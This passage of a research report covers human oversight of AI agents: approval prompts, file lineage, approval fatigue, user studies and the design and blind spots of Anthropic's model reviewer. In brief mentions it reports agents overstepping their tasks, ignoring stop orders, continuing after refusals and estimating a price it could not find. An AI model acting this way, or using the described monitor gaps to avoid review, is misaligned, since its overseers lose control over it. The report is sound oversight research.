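Software can help by recording each file's *lineage*, the sources that went into it. In Hossain and colleagues' system, a new file inherits the lineage of everything the agent read to make it:

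$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \mathcal{L}(z_1) \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{L}(z_k)$$

Here *z'* is the new file, *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>k</sub> are its sources, and ℒ is the lineage of each. The rule is deliberately cautious, so a file with only the totals would also have the invoice rows in its lineage. The system therefore has to account for how the agent derived the file as well as what it read.

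The information an approver needs can also be in the files that a command uses. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which programmers run to delete the files left over from building a program and then build it again. What "clean" deletes is defined in a separate file, the Makefile. In one project it deletes a folder of leftover files, and in another it deletes the source code and the project's history. The command is the same in both projects, so the approver can't tell from the prompt which of these it will delete, even if the prompt shows the command in full.

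The Caper system runs each command in an isolated environment and reports which files it changed and which connections it attempted. A reviewer then decides whether to keep the changes or undo them. In 102 tests with harmful code hidden inside a tool, Caper let harm through in 7.8% of cases, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. The reviewer was an AI model, so the tests don't show how well people would use the same report. Caper has to cut off the network while a command runs, because restoring files can't bring back data that has already left the computer.

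### Four versions of an approval prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested how much people benefit from seeing the missing evidence. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person approved or denied 12 actions by an agent working with email, cloud documents or purchases, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the actions were legitimate. The other half violated the user's instructions, and two-thirds of those violations were cumulative.

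The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. Another interface added the exact inputs to the tool. The full log also included the user's original instruction and every earlier event in chronological order.

The last interface rearranged the facts in the log. It showed the user's instruction verbatim at the top, the file's history beside the exact action, and, just above the buttons, a consequence statement connecting them. For the invoices, the statement began with "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", followed by a notice that the action would send this file to the auditor. The statement did not label this a violation, so participants still had to compare it with the instruction. They could also open the events that supported the statement.

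| Result | Conventional prompt | Exact inputs | Full log | Consequence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate actions approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| Workload score (higher is more demanding) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

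With the extra information, people became better at telling unsafe actions from legitimate ones, rather than just more suspicious of both. Approvals of unsafe actions fell by 31 percentage points between the first interface and the last, while approvals of legitimate ones fell by only six.

Most of that improvement came from adding information. The consequence statement probably works better than the log, but this is less certain, and there may be no difference. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe actions with the statement and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true effect under their model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

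The consequence statement led to better decisions than the conventional prompt, but it also doubled the median decision time and made the work considerably more demanding. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often an agent proposes something unsafe. If only ten in 1,000 requests were violations, and people approved each kind of action at the same rates as in the study, the consequence statement would lead them to let through about three fewer violations but refuse about 58 more legitimate actions. They would also spend nearly five more hours deciding, if the average times are close to the medians.

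Even without counting the time it takes, the longer prompt is justified only if an unsafe approval does about 19 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Sending confidential invoices to an outsider could easily be that harmful, but renaming a draft would not. The detailed prompt therefore makes most sense for a small number of consequential actions. The calculation is rough, because the difference in legitimate approvals was only seven out of 120, and people may behave differently when violations are rare.

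The statement did not help with every kind of violation. In tasks with 12 steps, participants approved 13 of 60 unsafe actions with the statement and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the violation depended on a connection across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each interface. These groups are small. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed for such cases, and that a diagram of the file's history might work better.

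All the consequence statements in the experiment were correct. In practice, software has to produce them, so the researchers tested their monitoring system separately on 120 scripted violations. It recognised 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. Of the remaining 13 across both types, it missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge six. When the researchers withheld part of the record, it recognised only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. A prompt that omits the relevant consequence could be worse than a plain log if users take the omission as a sign that the action is safe.

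### Clearer displays and false confidence

A display that makes checking easier can also make people more confident in their mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found this in tests of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

The first study used Magentic-UI's ordinary display, a long log of the agent's steps with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. The agent's most common mistake, made in six attempts, was to estimate the price of a child's ticket when it couldn't find one. Only three of those six participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added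 three items to a food order and believed it, although the shopping cart showed that it had added two.

The researchers then tried shorter summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. For example, the flowchart showed that the agent had visited a sensible website, but an agent can take sensible steps and still misread a price. The two summaries covered different tasks, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

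For the final study, the researchers combined the checklist and assumptions with the log and linked them to highlighted text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Result | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
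| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

With the ordinary display, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. With the new display they were about equally sure, so doubt was a poor guide to when they should look again. The study had only 12 participants, so these figures are imprecise. Of the changes, only the rise in confidence in wrong answers has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and it only just does.

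The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, participants saw a green tick. Trusting that tick is a form of automation bias that a better layout can't fix. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence statement than with the log. But those statements were always correct, and nobody has yet tested whether people would notice a wrong one.

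Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied finished answers, so their work is closer to output review than to approval. Their participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web, and many redid the task themselves. Someone who spends half a minute on an approval prompt has to rely much more on what it shows.

### What practitioners check and refuse

The interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues help explain what people look for in a prompt. Of the 115 practitioners surveyed, 73% said they fully understood what the agents did, but 63% had doubts about whether agents were really doing what they claimed. Almost half of the 18 interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. They mostly knew what they could observe, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure how an agent chose its actions or used their data.

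Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully and 34% that they skimmed them. When asked what they focused on, 32% said they checked the named file and 25% the command or title. In the invoice example, the file name and the command would both look fine.

Respondents also said which permissions they would never grant:

| Permission | Would never grant it |
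|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Administrator ("root") access to the computer | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | 23.4% |

Deletion is more acceptable than access to email, perhaps because programmers often have backups and can restore a file. One interviewee relied on backups but still preferred to delete things personally, after an agent had asked to delete the computer's entire C drive.

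Nearly all respondents (98%) were more willing to let an agent read something than to grant it other permissions. This is sensible if the main worry is damage to files, but a leak also starts with reading, as in the invoice example. The person who allows the reading may not know what the agent will later do with the contents. If a user allows reading freely, a later request to send a file has to show what the agent read to produce that file.

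Practitioners also judge whether an action fits the task, and 67% were less likely to approve one that didn't. This is hard to judge when a permission covers more than the task needs. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it also changed others. Another interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach was consistent with the earlier refusals.

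These are people's accounts of their own behaviour, and they may remember being more careful than they were. Software practitioners are also better able than most users to understand a command. Yan points out that people without that background often can't tell from a tool's technical name whether an action will spend money or delete something.

### What an informed approval needs

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives users five questions to ask before they approve an action they didn't write. What will it affect? Does it name a specific target or use a broad pattern that could match many files? Can they reverse it? Could it expose a password or other credential? Could they first get the same information without changing anything? On some prompts, users can also press a key for an explanation of the command and its risks.

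These are good questions, but users can't answer several of them from a command alone. A prompt should supply the answers wherever the software can find them. For the invoices, it would need to contain roughly this:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| The user's instruction | Send the auditor the summary totals only |
| The exact action | Send report.csv to the auditor's address |
| The relevant history | The agent copied individual invoice rows into this file |
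| The consequence | The auditor will receive the details of each invoice |
| Whether the user can undo it | No, because the auditor may read or copy the file |
| Gaps in the evidence | The software has no record of one earlier step |

Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports showing the approver the instruction, the exact action and the history, and gives weaker support for stating the consequence. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action is reversible because practitioners already take that into account, but the researchers did not test a prompt that shows it.

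It can also be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully restoring the earlier state: someone must have a complete copy of it, the user or agent must be able to put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a message after an outsider has received it fails the last condition. In the paper's file experiments, restoring a saved copy also erased edits that someone had made since.

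Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools with help from AI. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the drafts. Some differences came from unclear assumptions, such as who would have to carry out the recovery. "You can restore the previous version until someone else edits the file" is therefore a more useful prompt than "reversible".

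All this information has to fit into a message that people will read. Singapore's guidance on AI agents advises organisations to keep approval requests "contextual and digestible", according to Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems*. These aims conflict when the context is a 12-step log. For most actions, a short statement of the action's consequence, with links to the evidence, is a reasonable compromise. People can also make approval requests misleading, so the client should build them from its own records instead of the agent's description.

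Even a good approval prompt leaves out information, such as the alternatives the agent passed over. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies wanted to know which other options existed and what the agent had looked for but not found. Some actions also trigger no prompt at all. Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without asking.

Some of the relevant facts are not in any record. The user may have agreed with the auditor by phone that individual invoices are fine after all, or may know that the auditor left the firm last week. Software can show where a file came from and where it is going, but a person has to supply facts like these.

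## How often people catch a dangerous action

An approval prompt prevents harm only if the person refuses the harmful action, and people refuse very few actions of any kind. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company sees this as a sign of *approval fatigue*, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts. Its engineers noticed the problem within weeks, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

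### Approvals and workarounds in everyday use

A developer using Claude Code may have to answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, often in the middle of other work. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people spent a median of 16 seconds on even the shortest kind of prompt. At that pace, 200 prompts would take almost an hour.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people look at plans more closely. That is plausible, but people also have more reasons to reject a plan. A developer may prefer another design, whereas hardly anyone objects to a command that runs the project's tests.

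Many users arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without asking. Anthropic's figure is 5% for rules that allow any command, and another 43% for rules that allow anything run through a programming language such as Python. The second kind is hardly narrower, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. 62% of users had either switched off the permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

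These workarounds make the 97% approval rate more worrying. Commands covered by a rule no longer produce a prompt, so the prompts that users almost always approved should have been the less routine ones.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had permission to do everything without asking, which some users prefer to answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, but they do show that it sometimes does.

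Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about seven types of action. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was highest for connecting to the internet or outside services (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either, since 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who had not. People who use agents more may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference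 remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used them. The sample was not representative, and people may misremember how they answered routine prompts.

Salerno and colleagues point out that someone who keeps approving may be doing so out of habit, or because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. These approvals therefore don't necessarily all reflect trust.

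### Why a high approval rate proves little

Most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless, so even an attentive person would approve nearly all of them. If one prompt in 500 were for a dangerous command, a reviewer who refused all of those and nothing else would approve 99.8% of prompts, which is higher than either of Anthropic's figures.

The approval rate depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous commands the person refuses, and *f* the share of harmless commands the person refuses. Then

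$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - \left[\,p\,d + (1-p)\,f\,\right]$$

Here are four imaginary reviewers who each answer 10,000 prompts, 20 of them dangerous:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Catches every danger but also objects to some harmless commands | 20 | 280 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | 0.6 on average | About 299 | 97% |
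| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The second and third reviewers have the same approval rate, although one is completely safe and the other is almost useless. With *p* at 0.002, a reviewer who went from catching every dangerous command to catching none would raise the approval rate by 0.2 percentage points. The increase from 93% to 97% was 20 times as large. If dangerous commands are anywhere near that rare, most of the increase must have come from people refusing fewer harmless commands, perhaps because Claude had improved or because different people were using it.

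One in 500 is only an illustration, and the real share is hard to know. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's programming interface, about one in 125, were irreversible. Most of those were probably intended, since the category includes sending an email to a customer.

Usage records can't show how many dangerous commands people let through, because nobody has checked which approved commands were dangerous. Review queues have a similar problem when people check only the doubtful answers. To measure *d*, researchers have to plant commands they know to be dangerous and count the refusals.

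### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested how often people catch a dangerous command with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

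The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its model reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person. It blocked 937, or 89%. The model reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. The other numbers follow from these:

| | Model reviewer blocked it | Model reviewer allowed it | Total |
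|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the model reviewer could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the model reviewer would have blocked alone, and 76 points more than a person would have blocked alone.

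The testers also did worse on the commands that the model missed. They blocked 14.6% of the commands the model blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the model's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed instead of six. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous, just as some items mislead every annotator. A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses. Someone who had caught half of those 116 commands would have raised the combined rate to 94.5%.

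More reviewers would not have helped much either. Five independent reviewers, each with a 13.6% chance of catching a dangerous command, would block it by majority vote only 2% of the time. If any one of them could block it alone, the chance would be 52%, but all five would have to answer every prompt. The testers' approvals would also make poor training data for a model meant to copy their decisions, because 910 dangerous commands would be labelled "allow".

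If one prompt in 500 were dangerous, a developer who answered 100 a day would see a dangerous one every five working days on average. At the testers' catch rate, the developer would approve one about every six working days, compared with about every 45 at the model reviewer's rate. Willison (2026), a programmer who has written a good deal about the security of AI agents, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant prompts don't lead to safe behaviour, but stresses that the model reviewer still lets through 11% of dangerous commands.

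### How far to trust the result

Anthropic has an interest in the result of this comparison. It published the study to explain why it was making the model reviewer the default in Claude Code, and the worse people do, the stronger that case becomes. An independent replication would be valuable, but a moderate bias could not account for the gap, because the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the model. With over a thousand testers, the 13.6% could plausibly be off by only about two points in either direction due to chance.

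It is less clear how well the testers represent ordinary users. They were working on someone else's project in a test environment, so they had no files of their own to lose and may have cared mainly about finishing. But people who know they are in a study often try harder than usual, and the study can't show which effect was stronger.

The study also covered only one kind of prompt, a request to run a command in a coding tool. A person doesn't need to know programming to be alarmed by "Pay 900 dollars from your account." *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of misleading websites, found that people supervising a web agent almost always examined its action when it explicitly asked them to, for example before placing an order. But their attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen and they became less aware of the tricks on the page, so looking at a prompt is not enough to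 catch what is wrong.

A catch rate also needs to be compared with the number of needless refusals, because a reviewer who blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic does not report needless refusals for the testers or the model in this experiment. In its March tests, the model stopped only 0.4% of ordinary actions by the company's own employees, which suggests that it was not blocking everything.

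The planted commands may also have been easier for the model reviewer to catch than an agent's real mistakes. The reviewer checks whether the user asked for an action, and a command inserted from outside probably had little to do with the task. Real mistakes often look like part of the task. In an example from Anthropic, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" deleted shared copies of work when the user may have meant only the local ones.

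In March, Anthropic called the model reviewer "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The later study doesn't contradict that, because it measured how well people typically review commands, not how well a careful person can. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but the study gives good reason to doubt that many will do this carefully after clicking through prompts all day.

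### Fatigue, habit and rarity

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model reviewer's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would be expected to cause such a decline. But Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor decided where to place each dangerous command, and people who click quickly get through more prompts. Some of the decline could therefore have occurred because fast clickers made up more of the testers who reached the fiftieth prompt.

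Fatigue during the session can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Reducing the number of prompts would therefore be only a limited help. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, a closed-off area in which commands can do less harm, prompts fell by 84%. That would cut a session with 50 prompts to eight, but people might still miss five out of six dangerous commands if they performed like the testers.

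Many of the testers may already have had a habit of approving prompts. Research on security warnings suggests that habituation is a likely reason. People pay less attention to a warning when it keeps reappearing, as Wu and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Approval prompts are especially likely to have this effect because they look the same for harmless and dangerous commands, and the answer is nearly always "allow".

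In psychology, vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. An approval prompt nearly always interrupts a developer who is busy programming. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half of the developers agreed that agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

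People are probably much less likely to catch a dangerous action when such actions are rare. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where half of the requests were unsafe, people refused 45% of the unsafe ones even with the least informative prompt. That is more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, who saw only one planted command in a whole session. The two experiments differed in many other ways. For example, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had nothing to do except judge requests. Still, the comparison suggests that experiments with many unsafe actions overestimate how often people would catch them in everyday use.

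People can also miss a problem when no prompt interrupts them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants worked with agents that an attacker had supposedly taken over. In one scenario, they had to choose the best job applicant with the help of an agent that had read a hidden note in a résumé. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that anything was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could spot AI risks. The study didn't test approval prompts, so it doesn't replicate Anthropic's result, but Li and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both studies. They suggest that once people have delegated a task, they shift from asking whether it is safe to asking whether it is done.

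Seeing an agent fail can restore some attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), several participants checked later tasks more carefully after encountering or learning about a failure, but the effect appeared short-lived. Li and colleagues found that more than 90% of the people who recognised the risks afterwards reported being more cautious, though their caution may not have lasted. A client could use this effect by occasionally showing users a fake dangerous command and telling them immediately if they approved it. These tests would have to continue indefinitely, and they would add to an already excessive number of prompts.

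### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users often stop approving each action and let the agent run. Anthropic measured this in Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026 by comparing people who had used it for different numbers of sessions:

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Let every action run without approval | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
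| Interrupted Claude while it was working | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops, usually about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as people changing strategy, from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, that is a move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop. The company argues that effective oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters and doesn't require approving every action.

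The data fit this interpretation but don't establish it. Both rates are averages over all interactive sessions, so they don't show whether the people who turned off approvals also interrupt more. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so new users saw prompts without choosing to. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. They left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that they "don't intervene much more often".

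In Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because they found Claude slow or excessive (17%). Smaller groups already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Anthropic's list of common reasons did not include preventing a dangerous action. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. More interruptions may therefore keep the agent's work on track without preventing many more dangerous actions.

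Developers who give agents more freedom don't seem to make up for it with other precautions. Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy people allowed in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved each type of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations of work and action, more autonomy went with less careful approval. Autonomy had no reliable connection to the use of safeguards, such as restricting an agent's access, in any of the comparisons.

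People are also less involved in more complex tasks. Across Anthropic's programming interface, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, but a long task also gives an agent more chances to go wrong.

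The agent can make some of the decisions about when to involve a person. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Most of these pauses were about how to do the work, such as which of two approaches to take. Only 11% were requests for approval or confirmation before an action.

Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that watching and interrupting can fail too. The user needs enough technical knowledge to understand what the agent is doing and must be attentive enough to notice when it strays from the task. Both get harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in teams. Watching works best for mistakes that develop slowly. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it after a minute and lose little work, but a single command can delete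 a folder before anyone has finished reading it. An agent may also ignore an order to stop, as Summer Yue's did.

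## Handing approval to standing rules and model reviewers

Because people approve nearly every prompt, developers have looked for ways to ask them less often. One is to let users set standing rules that allow, deny or require a prompt for a whole class of actions, though users have to set these rules before knowing what the agent will propose. The other is to have a model reviewer judge each action as it comes up and answer in the user's place, which requires it to work out what the user would want.

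### Rules that postpone the decision

In August 2026, Yan compared these approaches with ordinary approval prompts in a study of 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Yan registered the main comparisons before collecting data. Each participant supervised an imaginary assistant through the same 18 scripted actions, which included answering email, getting the user to the airport and sorting out travel plans. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

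Participants in one group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model approved eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant. Participants in the third group first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

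| Result | Approved every action (34 people) | Model passed some on (44 people) | Wrote their own rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules saw far fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between the rules group and the model group is less certain, and was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Late in the study, Yan also added people to the rules group only, so assignment was not fully random. Among the 94 people who joined before that, the gap between rules and full approval was 25 points.

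The model in the second group could not block anything. It passed all seven overreach actions to the participant, so people made every refusal in that group too. The experiment therefore compares three ways of involving people and doesn't test whether a model can replace them.

The rules did little because most of them settled nothing. Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 said "ask", 16 said "never" and only ten said "do it automatically". The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total:

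| What the rule said | Overreach actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask me first | 199 | 133 | 66 |

Participants approved 67% of the overreach they saw in prompts, whereas people who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the same seven actions. Some of this difference arises because a person who strongly objected to an assistant reading private messages could choose "never" and so would not be prompted to refuse. But 60% of all 245 actions still went ahead, so this can explain only a small part of the gap.

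Yan could establish only part of the explanation. Perhaps people who had just chosen "ask me first" felt that they had already taken a precaution. Participants in all three groups reported high levels of control, including the group that blocked the least. In 56 cases, participants saw a prompt for an action that they had said before the task the assistant should never take, because the broader rule was set to "ask". They changed their minds and approved 24 of those actions.

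People had understandable reasons to avoid firm rules. "Never spend money" would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the 35-dollar ride to the airport that the user had requested. "Never access private information" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" because they could not know in advance what would happen that day.

Narrower rules might make the choice easier. Yan suggests that software could watch for repeated answers and propose a matching rule, such as allowing messages to one colleague after the user has approved several. For reversible actions, Yan also suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

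A firm rule also depends on software recognising the actions it covers. Yan simulated "never" rules with tools that a language model had labelled. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share missed to 11% but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%.

### Why these people refused more than the testers

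Yan's participants who had to review every action blocked about 60% of overreach, while the professional testers in Anthropic's study blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants had a much easier job, answering at most 18 prompts in a study that took about 11 minutes on average. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the gap, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

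The wording probably mattered more. Yan's prompts described actions in plain language, such as "Read your recent bank transactions", whereas the testers had to interpret a command. Like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, Yan's participants also had nothing else to do and often saw requests worth refusing, as seven of their 18 prompts were for overreach.

They also had some warning of what to look for. Before the task, Yan asked all participants eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, and five described something the user hadn't asked for. But the testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring.

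The two studies also asked people to judge different things. A tester had no reason to want the dangerous command, but a traveller may be glad of unrequested 12-dollar insurance. Of the people who reviewed every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which counted as overreach, but they blocked 68% of the other six overreach actions. Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, because the user can decide to authorise it when prompted. Yan's figures therefore partly measure how much extra help people will accept.

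### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic introduced a model reviewer called auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026. According to Anthropic's description of the design and its later Anthropic documentation, a tool call goes through up to five steps:

1. The software applies the user's standing rules. A "deny" rule blocks the call and an "ask" rule still produces a prompt. The software sets aside "allow" rules that are broad enough to let almost any command run.
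2. Most calls that only read files or edit them inside the project folder go ahead without review. Programmers can usually inspect and undo such edits later.
3. A fast filter checks most other calls and answers only yes or no. Its instructions are to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags a call, the model looks at it again and reasons through the decision before allowing or blocking it.
5. If the model blocks the call, Claude learns why and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the person.

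In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role that would have given full control of the company's cloud account, and the reviewer blocked it because the role went far beyond the request.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't read the results of tool calls, because they could contain a prompt injection. A separate check scans those results for suspicious content. As a result, the reviewer sometimes lacks context. If Claude cancels a computing job by its number, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether Claude looked the number up or made it up.

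Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Without the user's messages, a reviewer can't tell whether an action goes beyond what the user asked for.

### Mistakes about consent

Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the two stages together. A false positive is a harmless action the reviewer blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous action it allows.

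| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives among 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False negatives among 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| False negatives among 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most of the needless blocks but also lets through some dangerous calls that the filter had caught. Suppose again that one call in 500 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 calls, the filter alone would block about 848 harmless ones and miss 1.3 of the 20 dangerous ones. Adding the slower check would reduce the harmless calls blocked to about 40 but increase the dangerous ones missed to 3.4. The slower check is worth adding unless missing one dangerous call does more harm than about 390 needless blocks.

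If a model reviewer blocks a harmless command, Claude usually has to make only one more attempt, while a dangerous command that it approves could delete a company's database. But a reviewer that blocked one harmless call in 12 would hand control back to the person so often that many users would probably switch it off.

The 17% is also imprecise because it represents about nine of 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic used the same 52 cases to adjust the fast filter and to decide what the reviewer should read, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new cases.

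In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user might tell Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a program), and Claude might then try a *force-push*, which overwrites the shared history of the work. The reviewer detects the force-push but treats the user's request as permission for it. It can make the same mistake when the user approved something similar earlier.

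Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found "costs more than it gains". The problem is hard because people rarely spell out everything they are agreeing to. A reviewer that insisted on explicit permission would block a lot of ordinary work, but treating every hint as permission would let almost everything through.

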